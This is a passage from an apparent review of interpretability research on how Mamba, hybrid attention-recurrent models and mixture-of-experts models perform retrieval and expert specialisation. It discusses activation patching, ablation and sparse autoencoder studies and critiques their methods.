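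They confirmed this by averaging, for each name, the input to layer 39's state at the position after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model favour the new name more than 95% of the time. An average taken from one of the first three names in a prompt also worked at the other two positions, but much less well at the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. Layer 39 therefore seems to represent a repeated name differently from a new one. This is probably part of how the model solves the task, since the first and second mentions determine the answer, but the earlier layers that create the difference remain unexplained.

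The two discoveries appear independent. Wang and colleagues do not cite Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, and the papers used different main tasks, model sizes and patching methods. Wang and colleagues also report the shift in Mamba-130M on indirect object identification. However, both models come from the same developers, so a quirk in how they trained Mamba could have produced the shift in both. This is plausible because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that one of the convolution's four inputs was always zero in their model and suspected a bug in the training code.

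### The shift in models trained from scratch

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found the same shift in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, which makes it less likely to be a quirk. They trained small models of several architectures from scratch to recall key-value pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the model should answer "3". Nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to a useful degree moved information about the key "C" to the token after its value "3".

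Arora and colleagues' first test wrongly suggested that Mamba did not use induction. They corrupted the key and then restored the input to the second layer at one position at a time. Restoring it at the value recovered the answer in transformers but almost nothing in Mamba, because in most Mamba models the first layer had already paired the tokens and retrieved the answer. They found the pairing, one position later than expected, only when they patched inside the layer. A researcher who ran only the transformer test would have reported a false difference between the architectures.

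Mamba still differs from transformers in that it usually does in one layer what a transformer does in two. This difference seems to depend on Mamba's convolution. On a second task, in which keys and values were not always adjacent, Mamba models without a convolution learned a two-layer form of induction and stored the key at the value, as transformers do. Without a convolution, Mamba models failed to learn the original task.

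None of the three groups explains why Mamba stores each key-value pair one token after the value. The delay isn't necessary for recall. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* trained a simplified one-layer Mamba that stored each pair at the value's own position and achieved nearly perfect recall. But its convolution covered only two tokens, so at the position after the value it no longer included the key, which made the delay impossible. Training otherwise identical models with convolutions of two, three and four tokens would show whether Mamba learns the delay whenever the convolution is wide enough.

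## Hybrid models: how attention and recurrence share retrieval

Hybrid models usually keep attention and recurrence in separate layers, so researchers can change one without changing the other and test which kind of layer performs a given function. This is hardly possible in a pure transformer. Most of this work concerns in-context retrieval, which means finding an item given earlier in the prompt. Pure recurrent models are weak at it, and developers add attention layers largely to compensate.

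### Gather and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model has to output a letter, so it must determine the right answer and find the letter beside it in the prompt. Transformers use two kinds of attention head for this. A gather head condenses each answer option into its last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these tokens and copies from the right one.

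Very few attention heads are involved in retrieval. Bick and colleagues shortened Llama-3.1-8B and left only one head in each of its last two layers. The model still scored 66% on MMLU, but disabling either head reduced the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

They report the same two-stage pattern in two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, although it is less sharp and needs more heads. Falcon-Mamba is the better test of whether the pattern is universal, because Llamba probably inherited its gather and aggregate heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Llamba's developers trained it to imitate that model, and the heads are in the same layers in both.

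Bick and colleagues then tested a hybrid model, Zamba2-7B. They stopped nine attention heads from aggregating at the last token and left every recurrent layer intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tests that don't require finding the letter of an answer stayed at about 70%. They concluded that hybrids rely on attention for aggregation.

In a second experiment, Bick and colleagues added attention instead of disabling it. They built a recurrent copy of Llama-3.1-8B one layer at a time. The copy scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for the original. Putting back the original layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised the score to 50%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

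### What removing attention shows

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a sentence about what to do in San Francisco among unrelated essays and asked three hybrid models (Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma) to find it. All three scored 0% with every attention head switched off. Repeating the text and the question, a technique meant to help recurrent models retrieve, did not help. Keeping about 15% of the heads, chosen for their focused attention patterns, was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Michalak and Abreu called this "complete functional segregation" and concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

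That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment removed only attention. It shows that these models need attention to retrieve and that their recurrent layers can't do it alone. But if the recurrent layers prepared something that attention needed, switching off attention would still reduce accuracy to zero.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B with each type of layer removed in turn. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.489 to 0.250 without the 18 recurrent layers and to 0.214 without the 6 attention layers, where guessing gives 0.25. Either removal also reduced the score on a set of maths problems from 0.35 to 0. Because both removals break the model this badly, comparing them can't show which part does what. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that any removal gives every later layer a distorted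 input.

The claim that a few heads suffice has better support. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) converted two small transformers into hybrids. They kept the ten attention heads that mattered most for retrieval, replaced the others with recurrent ones, and trained the result to imitate the original. The hybrids reached at least 95% of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tests, whereas earlier conversion methods had needed at least a quarter of the heads. During training, the rest of the network could adjust to losing the other heads. The result shows that ten heads are enough when combined with recurrent layers, which may also help with retrieval.

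### How recurrent layers build the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, asked what the recurrent layers contribute when retrieval works. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", asks for the value of one key, and starts the answer with "The value of mango is", so the model only has to supply the next word. They studied two Qwen3.5 and two Granite-4.0-H models. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet recurrent layers for every attention layer. Granite uses Mamba-2 for its recurrent layers and has only four attention layers out of 40.

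To find where retrieval happens, Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and read out its prediction. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer, which they call the reader. They then treated each run of recurrent layers between two attention layers as a block and intervened on the blocks in two ways. Removal sets a block's output to zero. Transplant, a form of activation patching, replaces the block's output at the last token with the output from a different prompt.

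Suppose the dictionary includes "banana=yellow" and "ginger=steel". Prompts A and B are identical except that A asks for the value of banana and B asks for the value of ginger. The table shows what happens to prompt B in Qwen3.5-9B, with rates taken from 100 such prompts or pairs.

| Change made while the model processes prompt B | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "steel" |
| Remove the first block (layers 0–2) | "steel" in 1% of cases |
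| Remove the block before the reader (layers 16–18) | Still "steel", but the reader's attention to the right entry falls from 0.83 to 0.06 |
| Transplant the output of layers 16–18 from prompt A | "yellow" in 99% of cases |
| Transplant any other block's output from prompt A | Never "yellow" |
| Transplant the recurrent state of layers 16–18, just before the last token | "yellow" in 99% of cases |
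| Transplant only the input to layers 16–18 at the last token | Never "yellow" |

After the successful transplants, the model looks up banana even though the dictionary and the question in prompt B are unchanged. Zeng and colleagues therefore call layers 16–18 the Address block. Across three prompt formats, transplanting the block's output redirected 97–99% of answers in this model.

The word "ginger" appears shortly before the last token and has to be carried forward so that the reader can search for it. In a transformer, an attention head would have to do this. In Qwen3.5-9B, the information came from the Address block's recurrent state. The four attention layers before the block could also have carried it, but transplanting the block's input, which includes whatever those layers had written at the last token, changed nothing.

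The Address block could affect the reader's query or the keys that the query is matched against. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. Normally, the logarithm of the attention on the right entry exceeds the average for the other entries by 5.45. This gap shrank to 1.36 with the altered query but only to 4.80 with the altered keys. The recurrent block therefore mainly builds the query, which attention uses to find the value.

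### Why removal misled

Judged by removal alone, the first block looks essential to retrieval and the Address block looks dispensable. Both impressions are misleading.

When Zeng and colleagues replaced the first block, which they call the Encode block, with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, retrieval stayed at 100%. The block therefore does not need to combine information from different tokens for this task. It seems only to preserve each token's identity in a form that later layers can use. The loss of retrieval when the block's recurrent computation was switched off was part of a general breakdown, since the model's perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 10.6 to 1,059.

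The Address block looks dispensable because two later attention layers can recover the answer from weaker traces of the question in other recurrent blocks. How well they do so varies greatly across the Qwen3.5 family.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
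| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Transplants show that recurrent layers direct retrieval in both the smallest model and the 27B model, although removal alone would suggest that they matter only in the smallest. The results differ because removal tests whether the model still works without a component, which depends on whether other components can take over its function. Transplanting tests whether the component's output controls the answer when the rest of the model is intact.

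Transplants have limits too. They don't show that a model needs the component, and the 27B model evidently doesn't need it. The result also depends on how many layers the researcher replaces at once. In the 0.8B and 9B models, transplanting any single layer of the Address block redirected no answers, so a layer-by-layer search would have missed the mechanism.

### Exchanging blocks between model families

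Qwen3.5 and Granite were trained independently and use different recurrent designs. Zeng and colleagues tested whether one family's Address block could do the job of the other's. The two families represent information in different coordinates, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them, without changing either model's weights.

They first transplanted only the block's output. The output from Qwen3.5-0.8B redirected 98% of Granite4.0-1B's answers, nearly as many as an output from Granite itself. They then replaced the whole block, so the donor's block had to process the receiving model's prompt. The table gives the receiving model's accuracy.

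| Donor and receiving model | Block removed | Linear map only | Donor block with its recurrence switched off | Complete donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite4.0-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

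In the last row, accuracy is measured just after layer 19 so that later layers can't compensate. The intact model scores 0.75 at that point. This transfer mostly failed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the work is harder to move because Granite4.0-7B spreads it over two Address blocks with an attention layer between them.

The first three rows are good evidence that the two families share a mechanism, better than a high similarity score would be. If Granite had solved the task differently, a block from Qwen would probably not have produced a query that Granite's reader could use. The controls also show that the fitted maps alone don't explain the result.

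However, Zeng and colleagues don't report a control that inserts a different recurrent block from the same donor. Carrying a recently mentioned word to the last token is fairly simple, so many recurrent blocks might manage it once suitable maps connect them. The study also lacks a baseline exchange between two models of one family trained from different seeds.

### Tracing a key that the prompt doesn't name

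In Zeng and colleagues' task, the question names the key. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions where the model has to work out the key first. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must find Alice's name and then use it as the key to find the garden.

Activation patching is hard to interpret here because, when moving an internal state from one story into another changes the answer, that state might contain the key, the answer itself, or the position of the relevant fact in the list. Kale and colleagues designed pairs of stories in which these possibilities lead to different answers. In the donor story, Alice owns the ball and is in the office, and row 14 of the list states her location. The recipient story asks about a different object and places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall,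 with Bob's location in row 14.

| What the transplanted state carries | Place that should gain in the recipient story |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The position of the fact | Kitchen |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden |
| None of these | Hall, used as the reference |

They measured the key's effect as

$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}),$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the change that the transplant causes in the model's score for a place. Subtracting the change for the hall removes anything that raises or lowers every place alike. The places also swapped roles across stories, so a model's general preference for one place could not produce the result.

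Kale and colleagues applied this test at every layer of twelve models: five hybrids with separate attention and recurrent layers, two that combine both in each layer, and five transformers. In all twelve, the key's effect was largest just before an attention layer and fell across that layer, while the finished answer's effect rose. In Nemotron-H-8B, for example, the key's effect peaked at 1.13 before the last attention layer and was negative after it. Only 4 of that model's 28 token-mixing layers use attention, but attention accounted for 95% of the rise in the finished answer's effect. In every model, a probe could still read the key from the state afterwards.

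In four of the hybrids, Kale and colleagues also tested how the key reaches the attention layer. They replaced the outputs of the recurrent layers that seemed to contribute most to the key's effect with outputs from a story about Bob. In Nemotron-H-8B, only 10% of the lookup for Alice remained, compared with 72% when they did the same to other recurrent layers. The evidence that these layers specifically supply Bob's name is weaker, since replacing the other layers' outputs created nearly as much of a lookup for Bob.

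This agrees with Zeng and colleagues that recurrent layers bring the key to attention and attention performs the lookup. But attention probably also helps find the key, because in all five hybrids with separate attention and recurrent layers, a probe's ability to read the key improved most at an attention layer.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Hybrids usually have a few recurrent layers after their last attention layer. If these layers can also retrieve, the 2025 claim that only attention does so is false even for the lookup itself. Kale and colleagues tested this by replacing the layers' recurrent state at the last token. They asked the model where the ball was in a story that places Alice in the garden. In one run, the late layers received the state from a story that also places Alice in the garden. In the other, the state came from a story that swaps Alice's location with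 Bob's, putting her in the kitchen. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference between the runs must come from what the late layers read from their state.

| Model | Recurrent design | Factor by which the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" rose |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | Mamba-2 | 2.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | Mamba-2 | 1.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Mamba-2 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | Mamba-2 | 1.3 |
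| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | Mamba-2 | No detectable change |
| Nemotron-H-47B | Mamba-2 | No detectable change |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | Gated vector state | No detectable change |

In Nemotron-H-8B, swapping two locations irrelevant to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06. Another version moved the facts to different rows, and the answer depended more on the person's name than on the row. These layers therefore look up the relevant fact by its key.

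The effect rarely changes the model's answer, because attention has already made "garden" much more likely than "kitchen". If a model gave "garden" a probability of 90% and "kitchen" 3%, multiplying the odds by 2.7 would still leave "kitchen" less than a tenth as likely as "garden". When Kale and colleagues skipped the last attention layer's update at the final token, the rewritten state had more influence. The share of stories in which the new location replaced the original as the top answer rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron-3 Nano.

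A removal test would not have revealed this ability either. Replacing the late layers' outputs with average values lowered Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy by only 2.5 points, while the same change to five earlier recurrent layers lowered it by 7.6 points. This fairly measures how much the model relies on the late layers in normal use, but not whether they can retrieve.

Architecture doesn't predict which hybrids do this. It makes sense that RecurrentGemma doesn't, since its state has no direct way to store a value under a key. But the other two models without the effect use Mamba-2, as do all four models with it. Training data doesn't explain the difference either, since Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows the effect and the larger model it was derived from, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, doesn't. The kind of information also matters. Nemotron-H-8B's late layers retrieved places but hardly any room numbers, and Kale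 and colleagues showed that this wasn't due to the numbers' length. Researchers who studied only one hybrid could easily have reported the presence or absence of the effect as a property of the architecture.

### What each route carries from earlier text

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated attention from recurrence in another way. They tested two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After the model read some context, they discarded either attention's stored keys and values or the recurrent state, and the model then processed a question as usual.

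With only attention's store, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact items, and with only the recurrent state they retrieved none. But for instructions about which language to use, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only attention's store. With only attention's store, a model told to "Answer only in French" could name French as the requested language but still replied in English.

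The recurrent state seems to keep the general meaning and parts of words without recording exactly which words occurred. After a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state tended to report that "sleep" had been on the list. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight".

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that removing one route may put the model in a condition it never normally encounters. They therefore also combined attention's store from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested by the second.

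The complete failure of retrieval from the recurrent state is consistent with the two transplant studies because the experiments isolate different things. Afendulev and colleagues cut between the context and the question, so the recurrent layers still processed the question normally and could build a query from it. The Address block depends on the content of the question, which is available after the cut. The late retrieval that Kale and colleagues found usually changes the odds without changing the top answer, so an accuracy test would mostly miss it.

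Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the same cut in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, using more realistic questions and contexts averaging 84,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% correctly with both routes available, 20.2% when only attention could reach the context, and 5.1% when only recurrence could. Recurrence mattered more when the answer did not appear word for word in the text, where attention alone preserved 46% of the model's accuracy, compared with 63% when it did. Dictionary tasks, whose answers always appear word for word, may therefore understate what recurrence contributes.

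Lee and colleagues also showed that training affects how retrieval is split between attention and recurrence. Ordinary fine-tuning raised overall accuracy to 34.6% but left accuracy through recurrence alone at 5.0%. They then added a training step that blocked attention's access to the context, which forced the model to use its recurrent state. This increased the model's reliance on recurrence and made its overall accuracy 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Recurrent layers in existing hybrids may retrieve little partly because their training did little to encourage it.

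### Whether distance matters

Researchers disagree about why attention and recurrence divide the work this way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) proposes that distance matters, with recurrent layers handling stored knowledge and very short contexts, and attention needed to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. Afendulev and colleagues reject distance as the explanation because retrieval from the recurrent state failed even with short dictionaries and lists. They argue that attention finds specific items in earlier text, while recurrence lets that text shape how the model responds.

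Zeng and colleagues' results fit either explanation, because the Address block carries a specific word but only over a short distance. Repeating the transplants with several hundred tokens between the question and the answer could separate the two explanations. If recurrence is reliable only over short distances, attention should carry the key instead at that distance.

The known retrieval mechanisms may not explain every hybrid model's predictions. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) classified models' predictions on retrieval tasks by which of three known mechanisms would produce them. Qwen3.5-4B fell within the range of ordinary transformers on the paper's measure of reliance on position. In RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, nearly half of the predictions matched none of the three mechanisms. The cause could be an unknown retrieval mechanism or the models' small size, and the paper does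 not establish which. Running the same test on transformers of 1 to 2 billion parameters would help distinguish these explanations.

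## Mixture-of-experts models: what an expert specialises in

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many experts, and only a few of them process any one token. If every expert had one recognisable job, researchers could interpret the model expert by expert, which would be much less work than examining neurons or training SAEs. In 2026 several groups tested whether experts specialise this way, mostly with methods developed on ordinary transformers, and their answers appear to conflict. One paper concludes that these models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level", while another has "The Myth of Expert Specialization" in its title.

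### The router and its experts

For a token's vector $x$, the router uses a matrix $W_r$ to compute one score per expert, and the layer combines the outputs of the highest-scoring experts:

$$s = W_r x, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of $k$ experts with the highest scores, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is a weight computed from the scores. Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of its 8 experts per layer for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. Routing is sparser when each token uses a smaller fraction of the experts.

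A mixture-of-experts layer is designed with its neurons divided into groups, called experts, and the neurons in an expert run only when the router selects it. An ordinary feed-forward layer has no such groups unless a researcher defines them. A researcher can study the neurons inside an expert, the tokens the router sends to it, or the output it adds to the residual stream.

Earlier work mostly counted how often the router selected each expert on text from labelled sources, such as GitHub for code. The developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reported experts that favour particular subjects, but Mixtral's developers saw no obvious link between expert and topic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that the same group of experts, which it calls a "standing committee", handles every domain.

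### Superposition in small models

In theory, experts should be easier to interpret than dense (ordinary) feed-forward layers, because features in superposition interfere with one another, but can't if the router sends them to different experts.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 artificial features and then reconstruct them. One network had a single block of 20 dimensions, and the others divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension,

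$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions in each expert, $p_e$ is how much the network uses expert $e$, and $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared weights, which roughly counts the features it stores. A value above 1 indicates superposition. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs best, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

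This experiment is weak evidence about sparse routing in particular, because all three expert networks used between a fifth and a quarter of their experts at a time and differed only in the number and size of those experts. The measure is also ambiguous. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the network uses an expert, which sums to $k$ over all experts, and as the expert's average weight, which sums to 1. On the second reading, dividing by $k$ would automatically lower the value for networks with more active experts.

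A second experiment did make routing sparser, by increasing the total number of experts while keeping only one active. The experts tended to store features with less superposition than a dense network did, but these networks had only two or three features.

Less superposition does not guarantee that neurons will be easier to interpret. Two features can have orthogonal directions and still activate the same neurons if those directions don't line up with individual neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues make this distinction and acknowledge that their results may not transfer to large models.

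### Neurons inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used k-sparse probing to study neurons in real language models. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a linear probe on only the top $k$. The number of neurons a probe needs to do well shows whether a single neuron detects the concept or the information is spread across many.

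The study tested 58 concepts, such as adverbs, LaTeX subscripts and function definitions, on six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. Each probe was scored by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Experts outperformed dense layers in nearly every comparison, and the gap was largest when the probe used one neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, also outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, so a larger total parameter count doesn't explain the difference. Mixtral, with the least sparse routing, scored lower than sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

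### How the comparison could favour experts

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of each dense model and on every expert of each mixture-of-experts model, and reported the best result. They present this as a comparison of upper bounds. This method prevents a model from scoring poorly because of a badly chosen layer, but it gives the mixture-of-experts models many more chances to get a high score by luck.

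They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent it, so the experts' test sets are smaller and their scores noisier. The table gives the number of candidates and the average test set size, assuming that routing spreads the 5,000 sampled tokens evenly.

| Model | Experts used per token | Candidates for the best score | Test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | None | 36 layers | 1,250 |
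| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 experts | About 310 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 experts | About 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 experts | About 80 |

If every probe guessed at random on equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, the best of 36 probes tested on 1,250 tokens each would be right about 53% of the time, and the best of 6,144 probes tested on 80 tokens each about 71%. This kind of luck can't produce the near-perfect scores that experts often reached, but it could account for part of the gap. It is a bigger problem for the claim that neurons get cleaner as routing gets sparser, because the sparser models in this study also have more candidates and smaller test sets.

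Restricting the samples to routed tokens also upsets their original balance, because an expert that specialises in code will mostly receive code. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, but they describe no step to rebalance the samples afterwards.

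Testing on routed tokens is still reasonable, because an expert's neurons never process any others, but a high score may reflect both the router and the neuron. To separate them, one could shuffle the concept labels within each expert's tokens and repeat the whole search, which would show how high the best score gets by chance. One could also divide a dense model's neurons into 128 blocks, assign tokens to blocks with an artificial router, and check whether the dense model's neurons then score just as high.

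### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe entire experts. For each one, they found the passages in which it added most to the residual stream, measured by $g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, and had a language model write a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to tell 10 passages that strongly activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8.

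Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and another continues the names of chemicals. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad domains or particular tokens.

One test checked the labels of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences. For an expert that completes idioms, for example, the sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", and the test measured how much the expert raised the score of "room". In most cases the expert was the top contributor in its layer or among the top eight. Being in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the score at all is in the top eight. The test also calculated contributions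 without changing anything in the network, so it is not a causal test in the sense that activation patching is.

The other evidence for fine-grained tasks comes from sorting the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. In late layers, the tokens an expert promoted differed much more from the layer's average when the clusters were small. This is good evidence that experts don't each cover one broad domain evenly, but an expert that handled a dozen unrelated narrow topics would produce the same pattern.

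### What determines the router's choice

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is a linear map. If two tokens have similar hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ (the vectors the router receives), their router scores must also be similar:

$$\lVert W_r h_i - W_r h_j\rVert \le \lVert W_r\rVert\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert.$$

They prove a tighter version that accounts for the directions in which hidden states vary most, and check it in five models. They conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and that explaining it is at least as hard as explaining that arrangement. They describe similar hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but in their data, tokens with very different hidden states often had similar scores, so similarity is sufficient but not necessary.

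One study tested whether expert use follows meaning by running solutions to 30 competition maths questions, written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Each solution was represented by the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different questions by the same model. Two attempts by the same model at the same question overlapped more.

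This suggests that the way a solution is written affects expert use about as much as the question does. All the texts were maths solutions, so this doesn't show that routing ignores subject matter. In a separate comparison, pairs with one text from a maths collection and one from a general web collection had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and their expert use also tended to be less similar. The 60% figure also needs a chance baseline. If a model used all its experts equally, each set would contain 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67%.

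Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that expert use during the prompt poorly predicts expert use during the reply. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts for an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon until it started to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers barely affected how well the model predicted prompts, but made its predictions of replies much worse. The overlap in expert use across prompts seems partly specific to gpt-oss-20b, since it weakened without the chat format and did not appear to a comparable degree in an ERNIE model. Still, when studies label experts using ordinary documents, the labels may not describe what the experts do when the model answers.

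### Which features lead to an expert

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses SAEs to study the same choice and contrasts two hypotheses. The domain hypothesis is that an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. The paper's own hypothesis, superposed specialisation, is that an expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics.

There are two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert, just as features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share neurons in superposition. Second, developers train models to spread tokens evenly over experts. If a training batch is small and mostly about one subject, the model has to send that subject to many experts, so each expert ends up handling many subjects.

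For gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, they estimated how much each SAE feature in the residual stream helps an expert get selected. The estimate uses the margin $m_i$ between the expert's score and the score it needs to be among the top $k$. If feature $f$ has strength $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, its contribution is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^\top \nabla_x m_i.$$

Researchers took the 20 features that best distinguished each expert and sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. If all 20 features fell into one cluster, the expert would score 1, and random assignment to clusters of equal size would give about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore more related than random ones, but they still cover many topics. For example, one expert responds to C/C++ preprocessor directives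 as well as to spices and herbs.

The comparison with 1 tests a demanding version of the domain hypothesis, since features for Java, web pages and databases could fall into three clusters and still all concern programming. The random baseline is also approximate, because real clusters differ in size. This makes features more likely to share a cluster by chance and would put the true chance value below 16.6. Shuffling the features among experts would give a better baseline.

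Lasy and colleagues also tested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method. It scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, compared with 0.492 and 0.602 for labels that combine many SAE features. The method's scores are far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but the tests differ. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the original test, where half the examples are positive, but 0.26 on the new one, where 15% are. The original test also used the passages in which each expert was most active, while the new one covers all the tokens the router sends to that expert. The low scores suggest that labels written from an expert's strongest activity often miss much of what else the expert does.

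### Which experts produce a feature

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, examined what experts write. They trained an SAE with about a million features on the output of three layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, and the SAE's encoder is linear apart from a constant and a final selection step. The strength of any active feature $i$ therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

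$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{j\in T(x)} g_j(x)\,\big(w_i\cdot E_j(x)\big),$$

where $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights for the feature and $b_i$ is the constant. They kept the positive terms, averaged each expert's share over 1.5 billion tokens of text, and said that an expert dominates a feature if it supplies at least 20%.

Depending on the layer, 85% to 93% of features had one or two dominant experts. Unequal router weights don't explain this. In layer 30, the expert with the largest weight for a token had 23% of the total weight on average, while the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of it. Experts also dominated largely different features, and about 40% of pairs of experts had none in common.

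Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model label each expert in layer 30 from descriptions of up to 2,000 of its features. The labels fell into eleven groups, the largest being computing (28 of the 128 experts), text form (21) and mathematics and reasoning (20). Some experts are highly coherent. In one, 86.7% of the features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features drawn from other experts.

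The concentration may partly reflect how SAEs work. The layer's output varies greatly depending on which experts are active, so an SAE with a million features might learn features that mark a particular expert regardless of what that expert does. Repeating the analysis with randomly initialised experts would show how much concentration arises without learned specialisation. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model and that their SAEs are imperfect. The SAE for layer 30, which all the labels depend on, left 25% of the variance unexplained.

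### How far the studies disagree

Most of the conflict disappears once one asks what each study measured.

| Study | What it measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues, probes | Neurons, on tokens sent to their expert | One neuron often detects a concept |
| Herbst and colleagues, labels | Passages in which an expert writes most | A narrow task |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | The experts a whole text uses | Use follows hidden states, not the question |
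| Lasy and colleagues | Features that lead the router to an expert | A mixture of topics |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Experts that produce each output feature | Usually one or two |

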